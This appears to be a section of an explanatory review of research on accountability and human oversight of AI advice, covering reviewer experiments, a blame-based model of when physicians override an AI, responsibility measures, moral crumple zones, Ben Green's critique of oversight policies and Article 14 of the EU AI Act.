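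The link between feeling accountable and checking is only a correlation, and the researchers looked for it after the experiment. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making other pilots feel accountable might not change what they do. It is also hard to interpret why the instruction had no effect, because pilots already answer for passengers' lives and a researcher's request to justify a simulated flight may add little.

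A person can also have a duty to answer for a result without feeling answerable for it. *Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical paper on creative work with AI, predicts that people who feel they had little influence over a result will feel less obliged to explain it, even if their formal duties stay the same. If this is true of decisions too, a reviewer who mostly approves an AI's answers may gradually stop feeling accountable for them, and reminding the reviewer of their formal duties would not restore the feeling.

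Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable, probably because they caught more of the aid's mistakes. With so few students, the study could also have missed a real difference between the two aids.

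The experiment closest to current office work found no benefit. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. A dashboard that supposedly used AI rated every applicant, but for each post it overrated two and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

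One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read a warning that such systems make errors and an instruction to check all relevant information. The researchers told a third group that European data-protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection and that they would have to explain it afterwards. People who read the warning checked more than those with basic instructions, but those told they were responsible did not. Across the experiment, people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

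The instructions in *Check the box!* were a weak form of accountability, because participants did not know who would question them and had nothing to lose. But many workplaces do no more than this when they remind staff that the final decision is theirs. The legal notice was mainly about who would be at fault. The warning may have worked better because it described what could be wrong and where to look.

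Kupfer and colleagues also describe an earlier flight experiment in which crews of two were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Giving two people the same duty may therefore not help if each can leave the checking to the other.

The evidence remains thin. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability when people work with automation, one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and one by Shah and Bliss. That search missed at least the 1998 experiment with pilots. Wilkins then told 20 people that they would be interviewed after a computer game and another 20 that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

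Few experiments have yet varied accountability when people use language models. The recent medical trials tested the effects of answer order, planted errors and warning signals, but all their physicians diagnosed written cases and answered to nobody for the outcome. In a similar trial, researchers could tell half of the physicians that a senior colleague would ask them to justify their diagnoses in a few randomly chosen cases. If the researchers also planted errors in the AI's advice, they could measure whether accountability helps physicians catch its mistakes or merely makes them reject more advice.

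### How blame changes what people do with AI advice

Accountability affects accuracy partly because people expect more blame for some mistakes than for others. A physician who wrongly overrides an AI may have to explain why they ignored a system with a good record, while one who wrongly follows it can say that anyone would have done the same.

Suppose a physician and an AI are each right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions and their errors are independent. They disagree on 32 questions. The physician has some idea of who is right:

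- In 10 disagreements, the physician feels sure of their own answer, and is right in 8.
- In another 10, the physician leans towards their own answer, and is right in 6.
- In the other 12, the physician doubts their own answer, and is right in only 2.

Let q be the chance that the physician is right in a disagreement, O the blame for wrongly overriding the AI and F the blame for wrongly following it. The expected blame is (1 − q)O for overriding and qF for following, so a physician who wants to avoid blame overrides the AI only if:

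q > O / (O + F)

If wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly accepting its answer bring equal blame, the physician overrides whenever they are more likely to be right than the AI. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, they must be more than 75% sure that they are right and the AI is wrong. The table shows the results for several ways of blaming the physician. The last column gives the correlation between errors in the physician's final answers and the AI's errors.

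| Blame for mistakes | Overrides in 32 disagreements | Accuracy | Error correlation with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 88% | 0.28 |
| Three times as much for overriding wrongly | 10 | 86% | 0.66 |
| Five times as much for overriding wrongly | 0 | 80% | 1 |
| Ten times as much for following wrongly | 32 | 80% | 0 |

When overriding the AI is risky enough, the physician copies its answer, and the hospital gets no independent second opinion. Punishing physicians heavily for following a wrong answer instead leads them to ignore the AI altogether. Their errors stay independent of the AI's, but they also reject all its corrections, so accuracy falls back to 80%.

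These policies change only how readily the physician overrides the AI, not what the physician knows. Tetlock and Mellers similarly argue that accountability for intelligence analysts can only exchange one kind of error for another unless it changes the information they use or how they process it. In the example, no way of distributing blame can raise accuracy above 88%.

To do better, the physician needs new evidence. Suppose a five-minute check always reveals the right answer, and a mistake brings the same blame whether or not the physician followed the AI. When the physician leans towards their own answer, the risk of a mistake is 40%, so checking is worthwhile if they would give up more than 12.5 minutes to avoid the blame for a mistake. If they would give up more than 30 minutes, checking is worthwhile in all 32 disagreements.

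Checking every disagreement would raise accuracy to 96%, the oracle ceiling, leaving only the four cases in which the physician and the AI are both wrong. They agree on 68 questions, so the physician would have to check 17 agreements, on average, to find one error. That takes 85 minutes, so checking agreements is worthwhile for the physician only if the consequences they face for a mistake are worse than losing that time. If agreement with the AI is a complete excuse, the physician never has a reason to check, however serious the mistake is for the patient.

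Accountability can also lead people to override an AI just to look attentive. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 yes/no questions, and a manager expects a human reviewer to change 10 answers as proof of attention. If the reviewer cannot tell which answers are wrong and picks 10 at random, accuracy falls to 86% on average. A manager who counted overrides would still rate this reviewer as more diligent than one who checked every answer and changed only the five wrong ones.

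A better policy would be to audit a random sample of decisions, including some where the reviewer and the AI agreed, and ask reviewers what evidence they examined. If reviewers don't know whether the auditor favors the AI, they cannot satisfy the auditor by always agreeing with the AI or by overriding a fixed number of its answers. This policy would also come close to the conditions Lerner and Tetlock describe.

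### Responsibility without control

It is unfair to hold people accountable for results that they could barely influence. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer propose a way to measure that influence. They define the human's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the final result that remains once we know what the automated system did.

Suppose an AI recommends "yes" half of the time and a person follows its recommendation 80% of the time, whether it is "yes" or "no". Using information theory's measure of uncertainty, the person's share is 72%. It falls to 29% if the person follows the AI 95% of the time, and to 8% at 99%.

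In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), Douer and Meyer had one participant make decisions with an automated system while another watched. They used two systems of different quality. Observers gave too little weight to the system's ability, so they overrated the user's contribution when the system was far better than the user. A manager who makes this mistake may blame an employee who was right to trust the system. Douer and Meyer also warn that people who feel they contribute little may intervene more than they should.

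Their measure captures how much influence a person had but not whether that influence was good. A person who overrode the AI at random in 10% of cases would have a responsibility of 47%, while one who checked everything and found nothing to change would have none. Influence is also not the only reason to hold someone responsible. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* lists authority, duties, foreseeable consequences and opportunities to prevent an error as further reasons. A lifeguard who never looks at the water has no influence on a drowning, but we blame them because they could have prevented it.

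That defence of blame fails when the person had no realistic opportunity to prevent the harm, but people often blame them anyway. In surveys about imagined crashes, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people hold drivers responsible even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* compared a supervised AI with a fully autonomous one and found that people judged the supervisor of the supervised AI to be more responsible and more deserving of punishment. Giving someone a supervising role can therefore attract blame to them even if they lack the time or information to supervise.

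In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where accounts stressed the operators' errors although the control room had given them misleading information. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly manually in confusing conditions.

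One reply is that operators sometimes have control and fail to use it, and that nobody would bother to check if they could always blame the machine. But this justifies blame only in proportion to what the operator could have done. A physician with ten minutes, the original scan and the authority to reject the AI's diagnosis can reasonably answer for approving it. If a hospital allows 30 seconds per case, its managers should answer for most of the errors that a longer look would have caught.

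### Can institutions rely on human oversight?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues more broadly against using human reviewers as a safeguard. He examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The promise of oversight can also make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency adopts a system it would otherwise have rejected. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

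Green proposes to put the burden on the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

The experiments on human–AI pairs support much of Green's criticism, since people often follow an AI's mistakes and reject its corrections. Long use could make this worse. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, reports research in which systems that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to spot even obvious errors.

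But human oversight did help in some experiments. Orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures did better with an AI than either did alone, and fact-checkers improved on an AI's uncertain verdicts. Reviewers can also do things that accuracy scores don't measure, such as hearing an appeal or learning a fact that nobody recorded. Institutional oversight also depends on people. Tetlock and Mellers warn that reviews of process can turn into bureaucratic rituals, and an agency's justification for its algorithm could become one. Green's demand for evidence still holds, because an agency that expects its reviewers to catch errors can test whether they do.

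The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency termed "automation bias" in the article.

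For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally also requires at least two competent people to verify and confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This gives some protection against one person's carelessness, but both may make the same mistake if the system shows them the same two similar faces.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

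Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. The warning about errors made Kupfer and colleagues' participants check more, but the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial followed planted errors despite their training in evaluating AI output. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a provider could build a clear display, a warning and a stop button without anyone knowing whether the overseer would notice a wrong answer.
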